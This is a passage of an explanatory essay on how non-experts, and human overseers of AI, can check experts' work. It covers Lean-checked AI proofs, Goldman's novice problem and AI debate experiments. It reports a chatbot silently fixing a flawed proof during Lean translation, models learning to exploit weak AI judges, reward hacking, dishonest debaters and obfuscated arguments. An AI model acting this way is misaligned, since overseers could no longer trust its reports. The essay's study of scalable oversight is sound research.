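Wentworth then argued that reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If missing one carried the death penalty, he said, hardly anybody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that under the same penalty nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He thought people need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud to delegate work safely.

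Christiano also noted that finding a security hole in a program may be very hard, but confirming one that somebody else has found is usually easy. He had looked at entries in a contest for programs that seem innocent but secretly misbehave. He thought a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody had pointed it out.

Wentworth doubted that such cases prove much, because if some flaws are hard to recognise even when somebody points them out, few of them will appear on any list of known examples. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, to see whether confirmation gets harder. People can also settle a dispute about a security hole by using it to break into the system.

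A famous mistake in mathematics fits what both men said. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it, and nobody who relied on it had any warning of the flaw until 1890, when Percy Heawood drew a map on which Kempe's method fails. Anyone who followed the argument could then confirm the flaw on Heawood's map, as Christiano would expect.

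More reviewers help only if at least one of them could notice the flaw, so they don't help when noticing it takes a fact that none of them knows. The householder is in this situation, and it is where Wentworth's argument is strongest. Christiano's method of testing the disputed claim works only if somebody can run the system and see who was right.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says he believes that most of the goods in his house have faults he would have paid to remove had he known about them. He argues that in many fields most of the difficulty is in knowing what to look for, so people without that knowledge will overlook the faults. He admits that testing his view would take a great deal of work, because somebody would have to research many ordinary objects in depth.

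One reader reported the opposite experience. When he learned more about popular products, he mostly discovered clever features he hadn't noticed. He also thought a shopper needs only a purchase that improves his life, even if an expert with unlimited time could find a better one.

Wentworth also asks how anyone would state exactly what makes a refrigerator the best one for him. He doesn't know his own long-term wishes well enough to write them down. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about him were true. Similarly, a software customer may find it as hard to write a precise specification as to write the program.

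Wentworth describes such problems as lying outside NP. A reader objected that NP and similar classes contain only exactly stated problems. A programmer can write a program that would eventually solve many problems thought to lie outside NP, but nobody could write even an impossibly slow one for the refrigerator, because nobody has said exactly what it should look for. This correction makes Wentworth's point clearer. If a person can't say what he wants, a faster computer won't help him check whether he has found it.

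### Mathematics written by AI in 2026

Mathematics should be a favourable case for Christiano's side of the argument, because mathematicians state their problems exactly and a computer can check a proof line by line. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove.

Many mathematicians now use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so people can accept one from an AI system they don't trust.

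A person still has to check that the proof has no gaps and adds no assumptions, which is easy because Lean can list both. It is harder to read the definitions and the statement and decide whether they mean what everybody thinks they mean. For example, dividing any ordinary number by zero in Lean gives zero, and so does subtracting 5 from 2 if both are natural numbers. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but a novice could easily misread a theorem that relied on them.

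On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can ever break down and reach unlimited speed, which OpenAI says it can. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and another model took 17 hours to write it in Lean, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

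The mathematicians NPR interviewed for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Their position was much like Newton's with the slow clocks, except that a computer had checked the steps for them.

The Lean proof then turned out not to match the 166 pages. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how this can happen with a much simpler example. They gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, together with a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof, so the successful check did not reveal the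 mistake in the original proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found two places where OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code differ. In the first, the paper bounds a function using information about four more of its derivatives (its rates of change) than the result involves, while the code needs five, so the code's bound is weaker. In the second, the code uses a different argument to reach a different bound on the effect of pressure. They accept that Lean confirms the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean check is not a reason to trust it.

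They also prove that faithfully translating mathematical writing into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Wentworth's example, this result covers every possible text, including very obscure ones. A checker could again ask the author to clarify ambiguous passages.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have come up with two different proofs. Having two proofs would be harmless for somebody who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters more to mathematicians who hope to use the method elsewhere.

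Mathematicians have also questioned whether OpenAI solved the right problem. The Clay Institute's official statement allows a solver to add an external force on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses a very contrived one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts care about the version with no external force. Nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that the breakdown disappears when the force is removed, so OpenAI's method can't settle that version. Lean could not have revealed this, because OpenAI had met the specification. Mathematicians wrote that specification with care in 2000, but it allowed a solution that didn't answer the question most of them had.

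OpenAI published far more on 6 October, when it released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and that only about 42% of the main results came with a machine-checked Lean proof. If each group has one main result, more than 200 came without one.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within about a day because of errors. Somebody had found a wrong sign in one proof. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science. These quick corrections support Christiano's claim that a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody points it out, but they don't show how many errors remain in manuscripts that nobody has read closely.

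Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that have not been checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help a reader judge how much to trust an unchecked proof, since a model's proofs are more credible if it usually flags its failures than if it presents every attempt as a success.

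Some of the manuscripts are too badly written for experts to check. Infobae reports that one mathematician could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Another said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Christiano would tell experts to send such papers back. They could also ask for a Lean version of the proof. Then they would not have to read the prose, but they would still have to check that the Lean statement matches the problem.

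By early December 2026, independent review had made uneven progress. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the October release had not endorsed its findings when it came out, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One of the release's best-known results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture (another of the Clay Institute's problems), was still unchecked in late November. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist whose work the proof makes easier, said he did not know whether anybody understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report.

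Outsiders could not check another of OpenAI's claims because they had not seen the proof. On 26 October the company said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. In early November a committee of five physicists was still deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof, Hindustan Times reports.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. A Lean version of the proof has since passed a check, according to news summaries on AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. By early December the Clay Institute had not decided who, if anyone, should receive its prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work.

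Basu and Sabin report that three days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proofs about a problem related to P and NP. The problem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, called the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians know fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large grid. Anthropic argues in a 70-page paper that no similarly fast method using only addition and multiplication exists for the permanent.

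Anthropic's proof passed Lean and a second, independently written checking program. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the company also warned that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", and that Lean does not show whether the statements in the code match the claims in the paper. Comparing the two requires knowing what mathematicians in this field mean by a fast calculation. A reader who doesn't know that could run both programs, see them accept the proof, and still have to ask a specialist what it had proved.

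## Can someone who lacks the facts judge those who have them?

Anyone who needs a specialist has to choose one and decide whether to believe the answer. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson who relies on an expert must do so blindly. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman thought a novice could sometimes do better than trust blindly, and tried to work out how.

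### Two experts who disagree

Goldman's novice hears two people who both claim to be experts and who contradict each other. He has no opinions about their field that he trusts and no time to study it. Goldman compares him to a juror who did not see the crime and has to choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror can still find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help the novice in a similar way:

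1. the arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what people who can judge expertise think of them, including any degrees and licences
4. whether either of them has an interest or a bias
5. how often each of them has been right before.

The novice usually can't tell whether the premises of the experts' arguments are true, so the arguments help less than one might expect. Goldman calls such statements esoteric. The novice can still watch how the two experts perform. If one answers every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, since a well-coached witness can give those too.

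Counting experts works only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose expert X believes a claim H. The novice should multiply his odds on H by

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

If a second expert, Y, agrees, he should multiply them again by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false)

If each expert, working alone, is right 80% of the time, each ratio is 4, and a novice who starts at 50% should go to 80% after hearing one of them and to 94% after hearing both. But if Y believes whatever X believes, the second ratio is 1, and the novice should stay at 80% however many such followers X has. Goldman points out that this can happen even when Y doesn't always follow X. If Y copies X only 40% of the time, Y's agreement still adds nothing as long as Y is just as likely to copy a mistake as a truth.

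The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume experts are independent until he has reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in one field have often learned from the same person.

An expert's interests are easier to look up. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader could use that difference without knowing any pharmacology. The difference doesn't prove that the companies' researchers were biased, since companies may also choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. A novice will have much more trouble noticing a bias that everybody in a field shares.

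Goldman thinks that an expert's past success may be the best evidence a novice has for judging him. He argues that a novice can check some of an expert's old answers without knowing the subject, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check at another. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anybody standing in the street there on that day will be able to tell. If somebody makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, the novice can conclude that this person knows something he doesn't. In another of Goldman's examples, the owner of a broken air-conditioning system can't say which repair would fix it, but he can see that it works again after the engineer's visit. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there were thousands of possible answers and the expert picked the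 right one.

The medieval householder could use this method on his visitor. To use invented figures, suppose he initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the visitor understands how heat and fluids behave. Someone who did would get a surprising prediction right 95% of the time, and a charlatan 10% of the time. After three correct predictions, the householder should be about 90% sure that the visitor understands the subject, though he still wouldn't understand it himself. He would then have a good reason to build the air conditioner from the drawing.

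But he can't tell from those three predictions whether the visitor is honest. A visitor who knew the physics and meant to cheat him over the air conditioner would first have made the same correct predictions. They are also evidence only about the subject he tested, since a visitor who can cure fevers may know nothing about pumps.

Once a novice has verified that a few people are experts, he can ask them about others and give some credit to the people they trained. Goldman still calls his conclusion mixed, because a novice can only occasionally learn the track records of the two experts he is comparing. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

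### Fields where only experts can test experts

Anyone can check a prediction of an eclipse by waiting to see whether it happens. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen considers fields that offer no such check. He calls a field a cognitive island if it takes expertise to evaluate its experts. This requires that people without the expertise have no test for it, and that the field isn't linked to another field that has such a test. Morality and art are plausible examples.

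A person on such an island can become more and more mistaken. Suppose someone with poor judgement about painting looks for a critic to learn from. He picks one whose opinions seem sensible to him, and who therefore probably shares his mistakes. He becomes surer of those mistakes as he learns from the critic, then uses his new taste to choose the next critic. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber.

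The best reply to Nguyen's worry is that few practical fields meet his second condition. Most people couldn't examine a specialist in quantum mechanics, but they can tell whether their phones work, and phones wouldn't work unless the specialists had got a good deal right. The householder can feel whether his house is cool, so his problem isn't on an island. Nguyen himself argues that advice still has some use on an island, and that people there have some ways of finding experts.

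A working phone is evidence for what physicists believe about semiconductors, but little evidence for what the same physicists believe about the first second of the universe. A novice therefore has to ask whether the result of a test he can make depends on the particular claim he wants to judge.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is less hopeful than Goldman. It agrees that a novice has little prospect of settling the experts' question himself, but argues for giving up the problem Goldman set.

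### Picking the right answer from four

Goldman and Nguyen argued from examples, but in 2023 David Rein and colleagues measured how well clever outsiders do when they have the internet instead of an expert. They had specialists in biology, physics and chemistry write difficult multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, that were meant to be hard to solve by searching the web. The resulting set of 448 questions is called GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". The researchers then gave the questions to experts in the relevant field and to highly skilled people from outside it.

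*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the outsiders got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. They spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use the web freely. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect.

If an outsider either knew the answer or picked one of the four at random, the share k that they knew satisfies

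k + (1 − k) ÷ 4 = 0.34

which gives k = 0.12. Half an hour of searching therefore settled about one question in eight. By the same sum, the experts knew a little over half.

The outsiders only had to recognise the right answer, since every question listed it alongside three wrong ones. They were much like the householder with one good blueprint and three broken ones, and searching the web did not make up for the training they lacked. But nobody argued for or explained any of the answers, and the outsiders couldn't test them. The question writers also tried to write questions that outsiders would get wrong, so people would presumably do better on ordinary questions from another field.

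(Many people now use a harder selection of 198 questions, called GPQA Diamond. It keeps only questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the outsiders got wrong, so the outsiders' low score on it is partly a result of how the researchers chose it.)

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on it, and later models have done substantially better. An outsider today could ask a model for the answer, but would then have to decide whether to believe it.

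### Judges who cannot read the story

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way for people to judge AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person picks the winner. The idea draws partly on interactive proofs, but the judge reads ordinary arguments instead of checking calculations. Irving and his colleagues hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

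Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They asked judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a science-fiction story the judges weren't allowed to read. Two debaters who had read the story each argued for one of the answers. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debating team. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round.

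In other sessions, the judge had a single adviser, whom the researchers told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This arrangement is called consultancy. Michael and colleagues also ran both arrangements with GPT-4 in place of the students.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions from the same collection, but all their debaters and advisers were AI models. They tested both human and AI judges, and measured how well each did without help.

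| Experiment | Judges | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human speakers | People | 84% | 74% | about 50% (chance) |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 speaking | People | 78% | 80% | about 50% (chance) |
| Khan and colleagues, AI speakers | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI speakers | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Without help, people's accuracy was close to chance. After a good debate, they were right more than 80% of the time, even though the debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment showed them only 3.5% of the story on average. That is close to the roughly 92.5% that Michael and colleagues estimate for someone who has read the whole story. The AI judges also gained a lot from debate, but hardly anything from a single adviser.

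Michael and colleagues read through the human sessions in which the judge chose wrongly. In 52% of the failures with a single adviser, the judge never got a dishonest adviser to reveal the crucial passage. Hiding a passage is harder in a debate, because the opponent has also read the story and can quote it. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had missed a good piece of evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie.

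The judges were also sometimes overconfident. In the human debates, judges who said they were at least 95% certain were right 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues' judges were more cautious. In one of their debate formats, judges had at least 75% confidence in about two-thirds of their answers, and 94% of those answers were right.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer has only one adviser. The experiments make that position look worse than it normally is, because a real adviser doesn't argue for the wrong answer half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. The judges, which were AI models, were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right or the wrong answer.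 Such a judge will be right about as often as the adviser and can't catch the adviser's mistakes. When the adviser had an opponent, the judges accepted its right answers slightly less often but were much better at rejecting its wrong ones.

### What happens when nothing is hidden

In the story experiments, the judge lacked only the text of the story, and genuine quotations could supply the important parts of it. Khan and colleagues say that without certified quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented another version of the story. The householder has nothing like certified quotations against which to check claims about nature, and even a true statement about pressure might mean little to him.

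Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They used nine sets of questions, covering mathematics, programming, logic, science and pictures as well as hidden texts. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine. They also did better with debate than with no help when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but on most of the other questions debate had a small advantage or none. This suggests that much of the benefit in the earlier experiments came from giving the judge missing evidence, and less from helping the judge reason.

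More recent work gives some idea of when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one AI model solve a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models, and made no difference in the other two. (The score is an average of how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions, so approving everything earns a poor mark.)

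In the three successful combinations, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input that makes the program fail, and the judge could work through that input itself. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the critic's disagreement as one more opinion without checking it. Goldman drew a similar distinction between following an argument and forming an impression of the person who gives it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

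In this study, later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single criticism gave the judge nearly all the benefit. But the judges were capable programmers by most people's standards. A critic could not help a judge who had no idea how to run the program on a given input.

The newest experiment with human judges is closer to the householder's position. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules). Nobody had a hidden text or certified quotations. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate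 between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, among those who had a single adviser. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people and that a single adviser doesn't. But the comparison favours debate, because the debate group started well below 50%. Random guessing would have raised that group's accuracy by nearly nine points, but would not have raised the other group's.

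Two other groups also read debates before a discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. The percentages imply that the three groups had 324 members in total, and that 157 were right before the debate and 190 after it, a rise from 48% to 59%. If all 324 had guessed at random, 190 or more would have been right only about once in a thousand tries. So debate probably helps people with facts they have never learned, but much less than it helped the judges of the science-fiction stories.

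Discussion with other judges did not make human judges more accurate. In the larger of the two groups, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The students in Neuchâtel had done much better with the puzzle about Linda, but anyone who had solved that puzzle could show the others why the answer was right. Combining votes worked better than discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers into group votes and gave confident judges more weight, the groups went from 45.8% right before the debate to 65.3% after it. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident.

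The results for AI judges were much less consistent. Many judges with no planted beliefs already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate made the Claude Sonnet 4 judges follow the belief they were given slightly more closely. Their accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. But debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges given the false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%.

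When panels of identical AI judges discussed a debate, judges in the minority often gave way to the majority. In panels of seven, those who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, where judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Goldman's warning about followers seems to apply here, because seven copies of one model are unlikely to provide seven independent opinions.

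None of this shows what would happen if developers used debates to train the debaters. Training would reward a system for whatever wins, including tricks that nobody in these experiments thought of. Carro and colleagues describe two recent attempts. In one, training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), models trained by debate did less reward hacking than models trained by the usual kind of AI feedback. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

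The gap in ability between judge and debater also matters. Elasky and colleagues report that Joshua Engels and others compared several methods of oversight in 2025. Debate did best at any given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate relies on an honest debater being able to point to the mistake in a false argument. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described a case where this fails, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater gives an argument with a great many steps. Each step looks plausible, and at least one is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to show the judge where the mistake is.

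The number 2⁶⁷ − 1 gives an example. After 1876 Lucas knew that it wasn't prime, but nobody knew its factors until Cole found them. Suppose that in 1890 a dishonest mathematician had told a judge that it was prime. If it had any factors, one would have to lie below its square root, which is about 12 billion. So he splits the numbers up to 12 billion into a thousand equal ranges and says of each range, "There is no factor in here." Exactly 999 of his thousand statements are true. Lucas knows that one of them is false, but he can't say which, and a judge with time to check only one range would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the right one. (It is the sixteenth.)

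If the judge rejected every long argument that an opponent called false, honest debaters would also lose whenever the truth took a thousand steps to establish. Lucas could explain his test, but a judge who couldn't follow it would have to compare two arguments without being able to check either.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate meant to deal with this problem. They call it prover-estimator debate, and it works roughly as follows:

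1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how probable each smaller claim is.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim, until they reach one that is simple enough for the judge to check.

The estimator can succeed without finding the flaw, as long as he gives probabilities that the prover can't show to be seriously wrong. In Lucas's place, he would say that each range has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. He can say this and still be sure that the number isn't prime, because he expects one of the thousand statements to be false. The dishonest prover could object that 99.9% is too high for the sixteenth range only if he knew the factor was there, and objecting would expose his own lie. For any other range the true figure is 100%, so the estimator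 is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to count against him.

That tolerance for small errors can also make an honest prover fail. Suppose the number really had been prime, and an honest prover had argued for it with the same thousand ranges. The estimator could still have given each range 99.9% and denied the conclusion, and the judge couldn't have told the two cases apart. So Brown-Cohen and his colleagues guarantee success to an honest prover only when the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its steps don't change the conclusion. A prover with a true claim must look for a stable argument, but nobody has shown that every important truth has one. A long argument in which every step must hold may not be stable.

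### What being convinced is worth

A judge who finds an argument convincing naturally takes that as a sign that it is sound. The sign is weaker the more often the same speaker could have convinced him of something false.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges with a single human adviser were right 74% of the time, and dishonest advisers persuaded them to accept the wrong answer 40% of the time. If half the advisers were honest, the honest ones must have succeeded about 88% of the time. A judge who starts out giving the adviser's answer a 50% chance of being right, and is then convinced by the adviser, should therefore multiply his odds by 88 ÷ 40, or 2.2, which raises that chance to only about 69%.

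In 2023, GPT-4 was worse at arguing for wrong answers. It persuaded judges of the wrong answer only 13% of the time, and of the right answer 74% of the time. Being convinced by GPT-4 was therefore stronger evidence that an answer was right than being convinced by the more skilled speaker. It multiplied the odds that the answer was right by about 5.7, which takes a judge's confidence from 50% to 85%.

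Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they made their AI advisers more persuasive. One model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. This made the AI judges less accurate, because it helped advisers defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. In debates, the same method made the judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the opponent.

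AI systems have become far more persuasive since then. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Whether somebody should give to a charity has no correct answer, so the donation result doesn't show that the systems can make false claims as convincing as true ones. But it does suggest that a listener's conviction now reflects the claim less, and the speaker more, than it did when GPT-4 argued poorly for false claims about science-fiction stories.

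If a visitor can persuade the householder of anything, the householder is as likely to accept a false claim as a true one. The ratio is then 1, and he learns nothing from being persuaded. He would do better to ask for a prediction that he can check next week, or to bring in a second visitor who gains by finding faults in the first one's drawing. The second visitor might say that a valve faces the wrong way, which the householder could check by blowing through it.

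## Where do comparisons between past and present knowledge break down?

People who study advanced AI care about the householder because they suspect that we could end up in his position. Nobody in the year 1000 could have recognised an air conditioner or a telegraph from a bare description. People in 1500 and 1800 knew more, but they too would have failed to recognise many later inventions. The argument is that people in every period thought their general picture of the world was about right, and later discoveries showed that it was wrong. We think the same about ours, so we should expect some good solutions to our own problems to look like nonsense to us.

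Yudkowsky asks why we should be the first generation with the true laws of the universe in our heads. An old rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace's gives a crude idea of how much the past might count. If something has happened on all of n occasions, the rule gives it a probability of

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

of happening on the next one. Ten centuries out of ten would give 11 in 12, or about 92%. But Laplace's rule treats the centuries as interchangeable, and the best objections to the argument are reasons to think that ours differs from the rest.

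### Did people always think they were nearly finished?

The usual evidence for past complacency is an 1894 speech in which the American physicist Albert Michelson said that future discoveries would lie in the sixth decimal place. Michelson thought he was quoting the British physicist Lord Kelvin, but Physics World's *When physics was made in the USA* says he was mistaken. In 1900 Kelvin gave a lecture about two problems in physics, which he called "clouds". One was that nobody could detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance thought to carry light. The other was that the theory of gases seemed to need atoms without parts, while the light that atoms gave off suggested a complicated inner structure.

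Only some physicists of the 1890s believed that their science was essentially complete. *A Sense of Crisis* (Kragh, 2012) calls this "hardly the generally held view". Physicists had known since the late 1850s that Newton's law of gravity did not quite fit the orbit of Mercury. *The Cultural Contradictions of Modern Science* (The Hedgehog Review, 2016) describes scientists of the period as unsettled by the pace of change and unable to extrapolate into the future.

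The premise that people in every era thought their knowledge was nearly complete is false, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A physicist in 1900 who expected surprises still couldn't have picked out the description of a working nuclear reactor from among flawed designs, because expecting surprises makes every strange design a little more believable, whether or not it would work.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

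Philosophers of science have a more careful version of the argument. Its older form, the pessimistic induction, is that successful theories of the past usually turned out to be false, so ours probably will too. In 2001 Kyle Stanford proposed a "new induction" about scientists instead of theories. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well and were accepted by later scientists, so today's scientists are probably missing some too. *Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future* (2021) explains that Stanford appeals to history because the mere possibility of such alternatives would prove nothing.

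Stanford criticises reasoning by elimination, in which somebody rules out every possibility but one and accepts what is left. He allows that this is sometimes sound. *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record* (Magnus, 2009) gives the example of a murder in a remote manor with five suspects, four of whom have alibis. Elimination is much riskier when nobody can be sure that the list is complete. The medieval engineer rejects the air conditioner in roughly this way. He goes through the ways he knows of making something cold, finds none of them in the drawing, and concludes that the coil will stay warm.

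Stanford's history is mostly about people failing to think of an idea, which doesn't mean they would have rejected it if somebody had described it to them. Magnus gives an example closer to rejection. In 1785, physicists had only measured objects moving so slowly that special relativity and Newton's mechanics would have predicted the same results. If somebody had proposed relativity then, physicists could reasonably have set it aside as a fantasy, much as we set aside the idea that we live in a computer simulation.

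Magnus uses this example against the broadest version of Stanford's argument, because it shows that the existence of a better theory doesn't always make it unreasonable to believe the current one. It also suggests how we might miss a good solution without making a mistake. Given what they knew, physicists in 1785 would have been right to reject plans that relied on moving clocks running slow.

### What physicists now know about everyday matter

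The American physicist Sean Carroll thinks our situation differs importantly from that of 1785 because physicists now completely know the laws underlying everyday life, as he argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). These laws make up the "Core Theory", which combines the standard theory of particles and forces with Einstein's account of gravity where gravity is not extremely strong. Frank Wilczek, who gave the theory its name, writes in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that physicists have tested it far more severely than chemistry, biology or engineering requires.

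Newton's law of gravity didn't indicate where it would fail. It might have broken down for very strong gravity, as it did, or for very weak gravity or fast objects. Carroll argues that a quantum field theory, such as the Core Theory, does indicate where it could fail. If physicists have tested it up to some energy Λ, whatever happens above Λ can only slightly affect events at a lower energy E. The effect typically shrinks in proportion to E ÷ Λ, or faster.

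Physicists have used accelerators to test individual collisions at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts (eV), a unit of energy used for single particles. Breaking the bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV, so E ÷ Λ for chemistry is less than one in ten billion. Even the nuclear reactions in the Sun involve only around a thousandth of the tested energy or less.

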